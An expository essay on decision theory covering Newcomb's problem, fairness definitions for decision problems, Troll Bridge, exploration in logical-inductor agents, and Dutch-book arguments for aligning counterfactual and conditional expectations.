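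David Lewis, a two-boxer, considered in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) whether both sides could at least accept Gibbard and Harper's moral. He imagined a predictor who leaves the million only for people he expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standards, and who lets them know that he does this. A predictor can openly enrich people for departing from CDT, but the EDT version is contradictory. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, the supposedly irrational option has a conditional expectation of at least $950,000 and the other option no more than about $51,000, so EDT recommends the option it was supposed to reject.

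A two-boxer can therefore believe that riches sometimes go to the irrational, but an EDT agent has no reason to. Lewis thought the argument from one-boxers' wealth left the dispute unresolved, and Adam Bales defends the same view in *Richness and rationality*. The argument persuades only those who already think a choice should be judged by what was in the box.

### Whose winnings count

Schwarz goes further and doubts that one-boxing theories win more. He refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal and later published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his cases, a blackmailer is extremely good, but not perfect, at predicting who will pay. The victim can avoid ruin by paying $1, and knows that nothing like this will happen again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely receive threats. Schwarz calls this insane, since the threat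 has already arrived.

Which theory does better here depends on whether we count everyone or only the people who receive a threat. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay but only one in 10,000 of those who would refuse. Averaged over everyone, payers lose $1 and refusers lose 10 cents. Among people who receive a threat, payers still lose $1 but refusers lose $1,000. The choice of whom to count also changes which theory does better in transparent Newcomb.

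Schwarz agrees that the average over everybody can matter, since an engineer would look at it when choosing a decision rule for an agent's whole life. But the right choice depends on the environment. If someone offers FDT agents only bad options and CDT agents only good ones, the engineer should build a CDT agent. The engineer could also get many of FDT's benefits without using FDT. A CDT agent that is too proud to give in, even if resisting ruins it, is a poor target for blackmail, and one that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

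Schwarz also describes a case in which followers of FDT lead worse lives. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Under FDT, he should therefore have children. A CDT agent in his position has none and is happier. A commenter replied that the story is inconsistent if every ancestor must have made the same decision for the same reason. Schwarz answered that he meant a match between the decisions to be likely, not certain, and that he saw no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

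When pressed on which measure is right, he preferred to compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better by that measure. He conceded that he couldn't prove his measure was right.

Yudkowsky and Soares had tried to meet such worries by claiming only that FDT never does worse than CDT or EDT in a "fair" dilemma, meaning one that the agent understands correctly and whose outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in it. Schwarz replies that FDT comes out ahead only if "depends" has the meaning FDT gives it. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem itself isn't fair, because the outcome depends on the contents of a box, which the agent can't influence.

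This is a serious objection to using fairness to prove that one theory is better than another. It is weaker if we use fairness only to decide which failures should not count against a theory, but that requires an exact definition of fairness.

### What a payoff may depend on

Yudkowsky needed a definition of a fair problem because he wanted to criticise decision theories whose followers would prefer to follow a different theory. His Alphabetical Box example shows why that preference isn't always a fault in the theory. A superintelligence offers an agent $1,000 in box A or $2,000 in box B, and will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent picks a box *because* it comes first in the alphabet. It monitors the agent's thoughts, so taking box A to save her doesn't count. An expected-utility maximiser that could edit its own program would make itself choose alphabetically on this one occasion,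 but that doesn't make alphabetical order the rational way to choose.

Under the strictest definition of fairness, the payoff can depend on the agent only through acts it has already performed. Yudkowsky calls such problems *action-determined*. No agent can systematically outperform a CDT agent on them, because being the sort of agent that performs an act has no consequences beyond those of performing it. Newcomb's problem isn't action-determined, since the predictor fills the box before the agent acts.

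Yudkowsky's own proposal is looser. A problem is *decision-determined* if its rules depend on nothing about the agent except what it chooses in some decision it faces, whether it makes that choice before or after the rules refer to it. The rules can involve chance, so a problem still qualifies if the predictor fills the box for 90% of one-boxers. Newcomb's problem qualifies as people usually tell it, but not quite as Nozick wrote it, because his predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to decide by tossing a coin. The smoking gene problem doesn't qualify, because its rules refer to a gene, which is neither an act nor a decision.

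Whether a problem meets the condition depends on its rules, not on the outcomes observed so far. Suppose vaccine A makes everyone sick for a week, while vaccine B makes people sick for a month if they have unlucky genes and for a day if they have lucky ones. If only people with the unlucky genes have ever tried B, it will look from the record as if the choice of vaccine alone determines the outcome. But genes matter too, and people with the lucky genes who know all this would be foolish to choose A.

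Yudkowsky uses Parfit's hitchhiker to answer the possible objection that decisions exist to bring about good effects, and that a predictor who reacts to them in advance adds a side effect they were never meant to have, like paying people to believe that the sky is green. Rescuing the hitchhiker costs the driver $20 in food and petrol, and a hitchhiker who pays hands over $100. A selfish driver therefore has a strong reason to predict who will pay, but no reason to care how they think. However, a hitchhiker who won't pay never gets to town, and so never faces the decision that the driver predicts. Read literally, the requirement that the agent must face the decision excludes the case that best motivates the definition. The later wording of Yudkowsky and Soares includes this case because it covers counterfactual behaviour.

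Fallenstein restated the idea in *provability logic*, which studies what theories such as PA can prove about their own proofs. Let a and b describe what two agents do, and let P(a) and P(b) describe the outcomes that a problem P gives them. The problem is *extensional* if the logic proves:

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

In words, two agents that do the same thing get the same outcome. Newcomb's problem is extensional when the predictor runs the agent's program. Suppose instead that the predictor fills the box only if PA proves that the agent will one-box. One agent always takes one box, and another takes one box if PA is consistent and both boxes otherwise. Assuming PA is consistent, both take one box. But PA can't prove that the second agent will, because it can't prove its own consistency, so the first agent gets a million and the second gets nothing. A predictor that relies on proof is therefore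 unfair by this definition, even though it isn't designed to penalize any particular agent.

Fairness of this kind still doesn't guarantee that any theory can succeed everywhere. A LessWrong user called drnickbone described an "evil" problem for each decision theory T, and Fallenstein made the construction precise:

1. Work out what T would do in this very problem.
2. If the actual agent does the same thing, give it the second-best outcome.
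3. If the actual agent does anything else, give it the best outcome.

An agent that follows decision theory T always gets the second-best outcome, while a simple rival that acts differently gets the best. The problem is extensional, because it treats any two agents that do the same thing alike. So no decision theory that Fallenstein's framework can express does best on every fair problem. A commenter objected that the rival succeeds by thinking for longer, not by being wiser, since it first has to work out what T does. Fallenstein had a related result that, for every provably fair problem in the framework, adding some finite list of true axioms to PA lets a proof-based updateless agent choose optimally.

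*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* states the evil problem with monetary payoffs. Asymptotic decision theory is a proposal for logical inductors in which the agent treats an environment as a function, plugs different strategies into it, and compares the results. The original version counted a problem as fair if agents that do the same thing get the same result. Its guarantees also required payoffs to change continuously with the agent's behaviour and strategies to settle down in the long run. Together, these conditions excluded most games one could define, even predicting a sequence of bits.

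In the example, the agent picks one of two boxes, one plain and one shiny. The shiny box is itself worth $10, and a predictor has put $1,000 in whichever box it expects this agent not to pick. Let q be the share of rounds in which the agent picks the shiny box. Always plugging in "shiny" would earn 10 + 1,000(1 − q) per round on average, and always plugging in "plain" would earn 1,000q. The agent keeps moving towards whichever looks better until the two are equal, at q just over one half. Each fixed strategy then appears to earn just over $500 a round, but the agent earns about $5, because the $1,000 is always in the other box.

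*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* suggests counting a problem as fair only if it is *regret-free*, meaning that an agent that optimises for the true environment does at least as well there as it would have by optimising for any imaginary environment. The evil problem fails this condition because an agent optimising for an imaginary environment where the plain box is better would get $1,000. The problem passes if the predictor forecasts whichever agent is choosing rather than one particular theory, and every agent then gets $0 or $10. But the condition only protects agents that optimise for an environment in this way, so an environment that punishes some other theory can also be regret-free. One could define fairness separately for each agent, but ordinary games could then count as unfair to a simple-minded agent.

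Demski's definitions concern agents that face an endless series of problems and get their beliefs from a logical inductor. He calls a problem *fair* if it meets two conditions. Agents whose action probabilities settle at the same values must expect the same utility from each action in the long run. And an agent must expect the same utility from an action when it explores as when it chooses:

lim E(U | A = a) = lim E(U | A = a and S)

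Here S is the statement that triggers exploration. A fair problem is *continuous* if small changes in the settled probabilities make only small changes to the expected utilities. Continuity guarantees at least one equilibrium, where the agent's probabilities are a best response to the utilities they produce. A problem is *deterministically fair* if the payoff in each round depends only on the agent's action and the probabilities its inductor gave to its actions. Demski intended this class to be much narrower. He didn't expect his definitions to be especially good, partly because they make fairness depend on which inductor the agent uses.

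The definitions overlap without forming a neat series, as a few cases show.

| Problem | Action-determined | Extensional | Deterministically fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that runs the agent's program | No | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem, with a forecast from the agent's own inductor | No | No | Yes |
| The Alphabetical Box | No | No | No |
| Troll Bridge, where the bridge explodes if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
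| A troll that blows up the bridge only when the agent is exploring | No | No | Depends on how the agent explores |

The last entry comes from a gap in the wording of the definition of deterministic fairness. Suppose the agent crosses whenever the price of "the agent crosses" falls below ε, as in Garrabrant's remedy for the five-and-ten problem, and a troll blows up the bridge under anyone who crosses at a price below ε. The troll destroys exactly the crossings that the agent makes in order to explore, but it satisfies the definition because it responds only to a price and an act. Requiring the payoff to vary continuously with the price closes the gap, because the payoff for crossing jumps from −10 to +10 as the price passes ε.

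### Does unfairness excuse the experimenter?

Someone who wants agents to learn by experiment can use these definitions to dismiss the exploration-punishing troll. The argument runs:

1. A decision theory answers only for how it does in problems that ignore the agent's reasons for acting.
2. An environment that pays differently for the same act when the agent is exploring responds to the agent's reasons.
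3. So if learning by experiment fails in such an environment, the failure doesn't count against it.

Demski makes this argument briefly when he restricts his analysis to fair problems. He says that if payoffs could depend on reasons in general, an environment could be designed to punish any given theory. He adds that one would still want to handle some of these environments, so he treats the restriction as a temporary convenience.

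The Alphabetical Box is a good reason to excuse theories from some problems, but not from every problem that is sensitive to reasons. In an online discussion, one participant asked why decision theorists should define a fair class at all, when they could look for the theory with the best trade-offs over the problems agents will actually meet. If one theory does well on fair problems and another on unfair ones, an agent could work out which kind it faces and then use the appropriate theory. Another participant defended the restriction as a research method, because one class of fair problems had led to CDT and another to timeless decision theory. Both can be right, since it makes sense to study the easy cases first even though an agent that meets a hard one still has to choose.

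The claim that only a prejudiced environment would treat explored actions differently is weaker. The interviewer who hires security guards has no opinion about exploration and only wants honest guards, yet punishes habitual theft and not exploratory theft. Almost any forecaster with limited knowledge will behave similarly, because it knows more about some of the processes that lead to an act than about others. For the same reason, a predictor that relies on proofs in PA distinguishes between agents that act alike. Excluding everything that reacts to how an agent chooses would rule out most of the predictors an agent could plausibly meet.

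Demski's condition compares the rewards from explored and chosen actions, and by that standard the interviewer is as unfair as the troll. A defender might try to separate the two by motive, as Yudkowsky does when he contrasts a predictor who hates certain agents with one who cares only about the decision, but none of the formal definitions includes motive.

Excluding these environments also assumes what an advocate of experiment has to show. Demski describes his condition as a kind of assumption that randomised trials work. Under it, the agent can make its actions independent of everything else in the world, which justifies its learning from exploration. If asked why explored actions are good evidence about chosen ones, the advocate says that both yield the same reward in fair problems. If asked why only fair problems count, the advocate says that experiments are misleading elsewhere. Both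 answers are true, but together they are circular, because they show only that experiments are reliable in problems selected for that reliability.

A medical researcher also assumes that nobody tampered with the trial, but can investigate who saw the allocation list. An agent could run a similar check by comparing the crossings it made while exploring with those it chose. But the agent that most needs this check never chooses to cross, so it has no chosen crossings to compare.

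Unfairness doesn't explain all the failures of experimenting agents. In the version of Newcomb's problem that defeats LIEDT, the payoff depends only on the act and the inductor's own forecast, it varies continuously with the forecast, and an act pays the same whether the agent explores it or chooses it. The problem satisfies all of Demski's conditions. LIEDT's trials are clean and correctly show that two-boxing is worth 1 more, yet the agent earns far less than a consistent one-boxer would. A two-boxer can give the old reply to "why ain't you rich?", that the agent made the better choice every time, and this reply doesn't depend on the problem being unfair.

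XOR blackmail is similar. The blackmailer foresees the agent's response whether the agent is exploring or choosing normally, so once a letter has arrived, paying costs the same in both cases. LICDT learns to pay even though its experiments have the same results as its ordinary choices.

The original Troll Bridge is even harder to dismiss as unfair. In its simplest version, the payoff depends only on whether the agent crosses and whether PA is consistent. The troll doesn't need to know how the agent thinks, and would treat a rock that rolled across the bridge the same way. The problem is therefore fair even by the strictest definition, yet it still stops a proof-based agent from crossing. Demski has described his condition on exploration as a sort of "no Troll Bridge" condition. It excludes versions in which the troll watches for exploration, but not the simplest version.

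### Telling a real problem from sabotage

If the formal definitions count some traps as fair and some ordinary predictors as unfair, we may want another way to decide which failures matter. Demski offers two tests in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) for separating what he calls the real Troll Bridge from problems that merely sabotage the agent.

One test is whether the agent fails regardless of its initial beliefs. A troll that punishes only exploration doesn't meet this test, because it traps only learners that start out pessimistic. Demski considers this unfortunate and a real drawback of detectable exploration, but less serious than a proof that stops every agent of a certain kind.

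The other test is whether the agent still seems to have a way out when failure is certain. The more hostile troll also punishes anyone without a record of successful crossings. Every learner fails against it, but none seems foolish, because none has a way out. In Troll Bridge, by contrast, it is natural to feel that the agent could just cross safely.

Demski applies this second test to a troll that might defeat his own later proposals. The troll blows up the bridge under any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional expectations, which means any agent that chooses differently from EDT. EDT agents don't cross, and everyone who might cross would be punished, so everyone should stay off the bridge and there is no dilemma.

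Both tests count against the experimenting agents in the cases where unfairness does not excuse them. LIEDT ends up two-boxing whichever logical inductor supplies its beliefs, so its starting prices are not the cause. It also has an obvious remedy, because the forecast would soon rise if it one-boxed on ordinary days. Likewise, an agent that pays the blackmailer could stop paying and would then receive hardly any letters.

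The evil problems show a weakness in the second test. Suppose that an agent following T is about to take the shiny box, knowing that the money is in the plain one. If we hold the prediction fixed, the agent could escape by taking the plain box. If the prediction would have changed along with the choice, the money would have been in the shiny box and the agent could not escape. Whether an agent could have escaped therefore depends on what would have happened if its program had given a different output. This means that applying the test requires a view about logical counterfactuals, even though the test was supposed to help in judging theories of them.

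The test still works well in problems without the disputed dependence. Only agents that reason in PA, and perhaps their defenders, think that crossing the bridge would make PA inconsistent. So people with quite different views of counterfactuals can agree that the agent in the simplest Troll Bridge had a better option.

### A trap for almost every explorer

*Musings on Exploration* offers a different defense of exploring agents against the troll. In its version of the problem, staying off the bridge is worth 0.5, a safe crossing is worth 1 and an explosion is worth 0. The troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent's exploration rule made it cross. If a similar trap would catch nearly every way of learning from experience, then being caught is not a fault specific to agents with an explicit exploration rule.

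The argument goes through the standard methods for multi-armed bandits and finds a troll for each:

| How the learner explores | When the troll blows up the bridge |
|---|---|
| It acts at random on a small share of rounds. | The crossing was random. |
| It overestimates options it has rarely tried, and returns to neglected ones less and less often. | The rule for neglected options caused the crossing. |
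| It adds a bonus to each option for what it could learn by trying it. | The bonus for crossing is above some threshold. |

The learner with a bonus shows how this works without any random step. Suppose it estimates that crossing is worth only 0.3, but adds 0.3 for the information it would gain. The total of 0.6 is more than the 0.5 for staying, so it crosses. The troll blows up the bridge because the bonus is above 0.1. The learner's estimate drops, and the bonus shrinks as it gains experience. By the time the bonus is small enough for a crossing to be safe, the total is below 0.5 and the learner never crosses again.

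Thompson sampling has no separate exploration rule, so it seemed to be an exception. A commenter pointed out that it still randomises, since the learner acts on a hypothesis drawn at random. The reply conceded that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever the learner crossed even though crossing wasn't the learner's top-ranked option. *Musings on Exploration* suggests that even people could fall for such a trap, if the troll blew up the bridge whenever someone crossed while thinking that it would be fun to do something unusual and see what happens.

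It concludes that the environment is probably unfair, because the troll attacks the agent's ability to run randomised trials, which are extremely useful for finding out what causes what. If an agent needs a key assumption to perform well, one shouldn't demand that it perform well where the assumption fails.

The survey of trolls convincingly shows that every learner has some troll that catches it, but not that one troll catches every learner. For example, a random explorer could cross the bridge guarded by the troll that watches for bonuses. Fallenstein's result about evil problems has the same form, with a different problem for each theory. These results are a good reason not to demand an agent that succeeds everywhere, but whether a given agent's weakness matters depends on how often it will meet something that exploits it. Trolls that watch for exploration bonuses are presumably rare,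 but it is common for interviewers, customers and rivals to predict settled habits better than whims.

Most of these traps also need a pessimistic learner. The learner with a bonus would have crossed safely if it had started with an estimate of 0.9 and a bonus below 0.1, and the argument for the second method begins with an agent that badly underestimates the bridge. These traps are therefore not versions of the real Troll Bridge by Demski's first test. *Musings on Exploration* treats the troll that watches for exploration as the logical-inductor version of the troll that responds to PA's inconsistency. The two trolls exploit the agent in similar ways, but an argument that excuses agents from dealing with the exploration troll doesn't extend to the inconsistency troll, which also exploits optimistic agents and ignores how the agent came to cross.

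*Musings on Exploration* also argues against keeping forced exploration. It predicts that any agent with such a rule will delete the rule as soon as the agent can edit its own program, because the rule will sooner or later make the agent try something irreversible. A commenter doubted this, because an agent might recognise that it needs the chicken rule to reason about the actions it doesn't take. The agent might also recognise that how it would respond to a proof of its own action affects how well it can reason when it finds no such proof. The commenter thought it somewhat plausible that an agent could base its reasoning on the rule and then, for reasons the rule makes possible, decide not to apply it at the troll's bridge.

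## Learning logical dependence without forced experiments

An agent with no exploration rule still needs a reason to try unfamiliar actions, and it needs expectations about actions it is sure it will not take. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski tries to meet both needs by treating counterfactual expectations as beliefs in their own right. The agent starts with opinions about what each action would bring and revises them with experience, rather than calculating them from a causal graph or from its conditional probabilities. Demski wrote in 2021 that he had thought the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled" for about a year, provided that the mathematics, which he had not yet done, worked out.

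### Counterfactuals as opinions

The approach began with Sam Eisenstat, who presented Troll Bridge as an argument for choosing by counterfactuals. Demski was sceptical for a long time because he couldn't see which logical counterfactuals were correct. He gradually realised that Eisenstat didn't think anyone needed to know. Probability theory lets a person decide how likely rain is and only requires their probabilities to fit together, so that someone who gives rain 30% gives dry weather 70%. A theory of counterfactuals could likewise leave most of them up to the agent and add a few rules of coherence.

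Demski calls the minimal version *permissive CDT*, where "CDT" covers any theory that ranks actions by counterfactuals, physical or logical. Let C(X | a) mean that X would be true if the agent took action a. The theory has one firm axiom:

If C(X | a) is true and the agent takes a, then X is true.

The agent always takes the action with the highest counterfactual expectation. It has no chicken rule, because it can have a counterfactual expectation even for an action it gives probability zero. It can test a belief about an action by taking that action. Any further axioms must be weak enough to permit two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

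The agent is also never forced to explore, and experiments only when it expects the information to be worth more than the reward it gives up. Suppose its usual action yields 5, and it thinks an untried action has a 10% chance of always yielding 10 and a 90% chance of always yielding 0. One trial loses it 4 on average, because it expects 1 instead of 5. But the trial also has a 10% chance of gaining it an extra 5 in every later round, which is worth 0.5 per round on average. The trial is therefore worthwhile if more than eight rounds remain afterward. If the agent suspected that the new action would destroy the world, it would expect a trial to lose far more than it could gain and would avoid it, whereas an exploration rule would eventually force the agent to try it.

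The disadvantage is that nobody has shown how much such an agent learns. Demski hoped for a theorem, but expected it to need several assumptions. The environment must have no traps, meaning actions with irreversible bad results, or the agent must at least be nearly certain that there are none. The agent must get enough feedback about its utility. And the environment probably can't contain problems like Newcomb's, where the utility of each action depends on which action the agent actually takes.

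### A belief that experience never corrects

Demski's example shows why Newcomb's problem causes trouble. The small box holds $1, and the big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor foresees one-boxing. The agent faces the problem repeatedly and takes its beliefs from a logical inductor, in whose market traders now also bet on how much each action would pay. Let P be the market's probability that the agent will one-box. Some traders bet on the *physical causality hypothesis*, under which the choice doesn't affect what is in the box. Others bet on the *logical causality hypothesis*, under which the prediction depends on the choice.

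| Hypothesis | One-boxing would pay | Two-boxing would pay | Values when P is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 10P | 1 + 10P | 5 and 6 |
| Logical | 10 | 1 | 10 and 1 |

These values cover only the current round. An agent that mostly accepted the physical hypothesis would two-box on these numbers alone, so P can be near 50% only if the agent also sees some longer-term value in trying one-boxing.

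When the agent's choice is predictable, the hypotheses agree about the action it takes. If P is close to 0, two-boxing is worth about 1 under both, and the agent learns nothing by two-boxing. If P is 50%, they disagree about both actions, and the logical hypothesis is always right about the one the agent takes, so the traders who back the physical hypothesis should go broke.

It seems they don't. Suppose the agent one-boxes and finds $10. By the axiom, the price of the claim about one-boxing must rise from 5 to 10. But the physical traders conclude that the big box was already full, so two-boxing would have paid 11. If they hold most of the money in the market, they can move the price of the claim about two-boxing from 6 to 11. Because the agent didn't two-box, nobody checks that price against an actual payoff.

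A logical trader that bought the one-boxing claim at 5 and sold the two-boxing claim at 6 has gained 5 on one and lost 5 on the other. If the agent two-boxes instead, it finds $1, and the physical traders conclude that the box was empty and one-boxing would have paid 0. The logical trader again gains 5 on one claim and loses 5 on the other. Betting on only one claim doesn't help, because each price is the average of the two values it could move to.

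Demski had not proved that the physical hypothesis can survive forever, and a commenter argued that it might not. A claim about an untaken action never pays out, so it is worth only what someone will pay for it later. If its price stayed at 6, the logical trader would lose nothing on it and keep the 5 it gained on the other claim. Demski answered that the price would move, because the richest traders think they have learned what was in the box. He added that he had tried and failed to show that the physical hypothesis loses, and would be glad to be wrong.

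### Bets with a refund

The logical trader's difficulty is that it can lose money on an action that never happens. Demski's preferred remedy is to cancel those bets. If the agent doesn't take the action that a bet concerns, everyone gets their money back. With P at 50% and the same prices as before, the logical trader's results are:

| Type of bet and agent's choice | Claim on one-boxing, bought at 5 | Claim on two-boxing, sold at 6 | Total |
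|---|---|---|---|
| No refund, agent one-boxes | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| No refund, agent two-boxes | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| Refund, agent one-boxes | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Refund, agent two-boxes | 0 | +5 | +5 |

With refunds, the logical trader gains 5 whichever action the agent takes. It keeps winning money from the physical traders until its prices prevail and the agent one-boxes.

Refunded bets work only while the agent takes each action some of the time. If the agent always two-boxes, every bet conditional on one-boxing is refunded, so a rich trader can hold the price of those bets at any level, as in the five-and-ten problem. Demski therefore thinks that an agent using refunded bets will probably still need the chicken rule, which permissive CDT had avoided.

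Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* offers, as a natural baseline, a scheme with the same strength and weakness. (A Garrabrant inductor is a logical inductor.) Each trader takes a possible action as an input and trades as if the agent will take it. The agent runs the market once for each action, which gives it a separate set of beliefs for each, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The scheme then scores each trader only on the trades it made for the action the agent took. A trader that predicts a full box given the input "one-box" therefore can't lose money on rounds when the agent two-boxes. But a trader that predicts disaster from an action the agent never takes can't lose money either, and Benson-Tilsen expected the scheme to suffer from spurious counterfactuals.

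Eisenstat once defended the agent that sticks to the physical hypothesis. This agent one-boxes only for information, never for the money in that round. So it may believe that the predictor rewards exploration and would leave the big box empty if the agent one-boxed for the money. Every $10 it has found fits this belief, and on ordinary rounds it reasonably takes both boxes.

Demski grants that an agent in such an environment couldn't learn the truth by experiment. He objects to a learning rule that lets the physical hypothesis dominate forever even when the predictor treats all one-boxing alike, since agents should be able to learn simple facts about their options by trying them. An agent that wrongly accepts the logical hypothesis will also discover its mistake when it one-boxes on ordinary rounds and finds the big box empty, whereas one that wrongly rejects the hypothesis never one-boxes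 on an ordinary round and so never finds out. Demski left open whether a rule that learns to one-box in the plain problem would behave badly with a predictor that rewards only exploration. If it did, permissive CDT would have an advantage there, but only for agents that happen to start with the right belief.

### The bookie's argument

Eisenstat gave up permissive CDT because of a different argument, which concerns the agent's betting and doesn't depend on how it learns. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent accepts by its own standards but that together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes someone whose probability for a logical truth is below 1. If that probability is 0.9, they will accept 90 cents for a promise to pay $1 if the statement is true. The statement must be true, so they lose 10 cents.

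Demski argues that a bookie can do something similar to any agent whose counterfactual expectation for an action differs from its conditional expectation. Take the agent that accepts the physical hypothesis and is 50% sure it will one-box. Its counterfactual expectation for two-boxing is $6. Its conditional expectation is $1, because the predictor is perfect and it knows that two-boxers find the big box empty. The bookie then proceeds as follows:

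1. Before the agent chooses, the bookie offers it a bet for $2. If the agent two-boxes, the bet pays $6 minus whatever the agent finds in the boxes. If the agent one-boxes, the bet pays nothing.
2. The agent values the bet by its ordinary probabilities. If it two-boxes, it will find $1, so the bet will pay $5. There is a 50% chance of this, which makes the bet worth $2.50, and the agent buys it.
3. As the agent chooses, the bookie offers to buy the bet back for $1.
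4. The agent now evaluates its options by counterfactual expectation. If it were to two-box, it would expect to find $6, so the bet would pay nothing on average. If it were to one-box, the bet would be void. The agent sells the bet.
5. The agent has lost $1, whichever choice it makes.

If the agent had kept the bet and two-boxed, it would have collected $5. The method works for any gap between the two expectations. Before the choice, the agent values a suitable bet at the probability of the action times the gap, but when it chooses, it values the same bet at zero. The bookie can sell the bet for a little less than the earlier value and buy it back for half of what the agent paid.

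The bookie needs no inside information, because it uses only the agent's own probabilities and expectations, and it doesn't know which action the agent will take. The agent also learns nothing between the two offers. Even if it did, Demski argues, it shouldn't buy a bet that it foresees wanting to sell at a loss whatever it learns.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, make a related argument with a single choice. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that it predicted the buyer would not take, and its predictions are right 75% of the time. At least one box must hold $3, so a CDT agent must think at least one box has a 50% or greater chance of holding the money. It values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it. But the box a buyer takes holds $3 only if the seller predicted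 wrongly, which happens 25% of the time, so the box is worth $0.75 on average and the buyer loses an average of 25 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the case to a sequence of choices that forms a Dutch book.

### Ways to escape the bookie

An agent that already knows which action it will take can avoid exploitation. If it is sure it will two-box, its counterfactual and conditional expectations for two-boxing are both $1. They may still differ for one-boxing, but the agent would pay nothing for a bet on an action it is certain not to take. Demski accepts this limit but notes that it is a drawback for causal decision theorists, who can no longer recommend the usual balanced uncertainty in Death in Damascus. Someone who is equally likely to choose either city, and thinks that Death has foreseen the choice, has a gap between counterfactual and conditional expectations that a bookie can exploit.

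Critics of the argument have also asked where the agent's uncertainty comes from. Suppose the agent always two-boxes except when exploration forces it to one-box, and it buys a bet on one-boxing. It sells the bet back at a small loss on ordinary rounds, but on exploratory rounds it has no chance to sell and the bet pays nearly $10. The agent can come out ahead on average, so the bookie has no guaranteed profit. Alternatively, the agent may be unsure because it expects to learn something before it acts. Its expectations can then change between the two offers, and the argument for selling the bet back fails.

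Demski replies that he is judging the advice a theory gives, and that CDT would still advise the exploring agent to sell. This is a fair standard for a theory that is supposed to advise everyone, but it means that the exploring agent itself doesn't suffer the sure loss. His stronger reply is that an agent that relies on a logical inductor can remain unsure which action has the higher expectation until the last moment, because it hasn't finished the calculation. Its uncertainty doesn't come from a device that chooses for it.

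The argument also assumes that buying the bet doesn't affect what the agent later does. One commenter thought that it might, in which case the bookie could only limit how far the two expectations differ. Demski proposes making the bet a thousand times smaller, so that it matters less than everything else the agent cares about. He concedes that this isn't completely convincing, but points out that ordinary Dutch book arguments also assume that bets don't influence the events they concern.

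The amount the bookie can take is proportional to the action's probability, as Demski observed in his earlier *Dutch-Booking CDT*. If the agent gives two-boxing a probability of one in a million, a gap of $5 lets the bookie take at most a few millionths of a dollar. Traditional Dutch-book arguments count any sure loss as irrational, but the standard for logical inductors forbids only losses that an efficient trader can make grow without limit. That standard lets an agent keep large gaps, and keep them longer, for actions it rarely takes. Demski also wondered how much weight a Dutch book should carry.

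Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the two expectations should agree, and a two-boxer could make them agree by changing the conditional expectation. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz discusses philosophers who think that a deliberating agent should treat its acts as evidentially independent of the past. If they are right, EDT also recommends two-boxing, and there is no difference between the expectations for the bookie to exploit. This view is hard to maintain for an agent that has played many rounds against a perfect predictor, since the agent would have to ignore that the big box was full every time it one-boxed.

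### Agreeing in fact, differing in a hypothetical

The Dutch book argument seems to lead back to EDT, but EDT agents refuse to cross the troll's bridge. Demski attributes this refusal to what he calls the *inferential theory* of counterfactuals, which is that an agent should reason about an action as it would about new information. Any agent that reasons this way has to accept the Troll Bridge proof. According to Demski, Taylor's *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* combines the same theory with the idea that no objective fact determines what would have happened. Demski accepts something close to that idea but not the inferential theory.

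His way out is to keep the two expectations equal without calculating one from the other. Suppose an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations are both 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. No bookie can exploit it. The Troll Bridge proof begins by supposing that the agent's logic proves that crossing yields −10. Under that supposition, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10, because no axiom forces it to follow the proof. So the agent would still cross, because crossing looks best.

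The troll doesn't punish crossing for that reason, so crossing would yield 10, and the supposition no longer implies that the bridge explodes. Without that step, Löb's theorem can't turn the supposition into a proof. The agent therefore doesn't prove by this route that crossing is bad, and its conditional expectation can also stay at 10. The two expectations differ only inside a hypothetical that doesn't come true, where the agent has no real money to lose.

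This example assumes that the counterfactual and conditional expectations are equal. Demski wants a theory, which he calls *restrictive CDT*, that gives a reason for them to be equal. It would add enough constraints to permissive CDT that the two expectations converge in the long run, at least when the agent gets good feedback. The constraints must not make them equal at every moment or let a proof of "if I cross, the bridge explodes" determine what the agent thinks would happen if it crossed.

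Curiosity could partly replace forced experiments. If the two expectations for an action stay far apart, the agent has reason to suspect that the conditional one is right, and finding out could improve many later choices. An agent that cares enough about the future will therefore keep trying the action until the gap closes. An agent that is short-sighted or fears a trap may never try it. Demski accepts this, because an agent that never tries an action probably has an ill-informed conditional expectation for it too. But curiosity can't close the gap by itself in Newcomb's problem, because the experiments that ought to refute the physical hypothesis don't refute it.

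### What remains unconstructed

Demski knew of two ways one might build restrictive CDT. The first is to find extra axioms that favour the logical hypothesis in Newcomb's problem and still allow the agent to cross the troll's bridge, but he had no candidate axioms. The second is to choose actions by the prices of refunded bets, which requires a new kind of bet.

The usual conditional bet, like those in the five-and-ten problem, is a package of ordinary trades. Here the package includes a share in "the agent crosses and the bridge is safe". If the inductor finds a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, that share becomes worthless, and the conditional probability of safety falls to zero before the agent has crossed. The package refunds traders if the agent doesn't cross, but it also makes the agent act on the proof and stay off the bridge.

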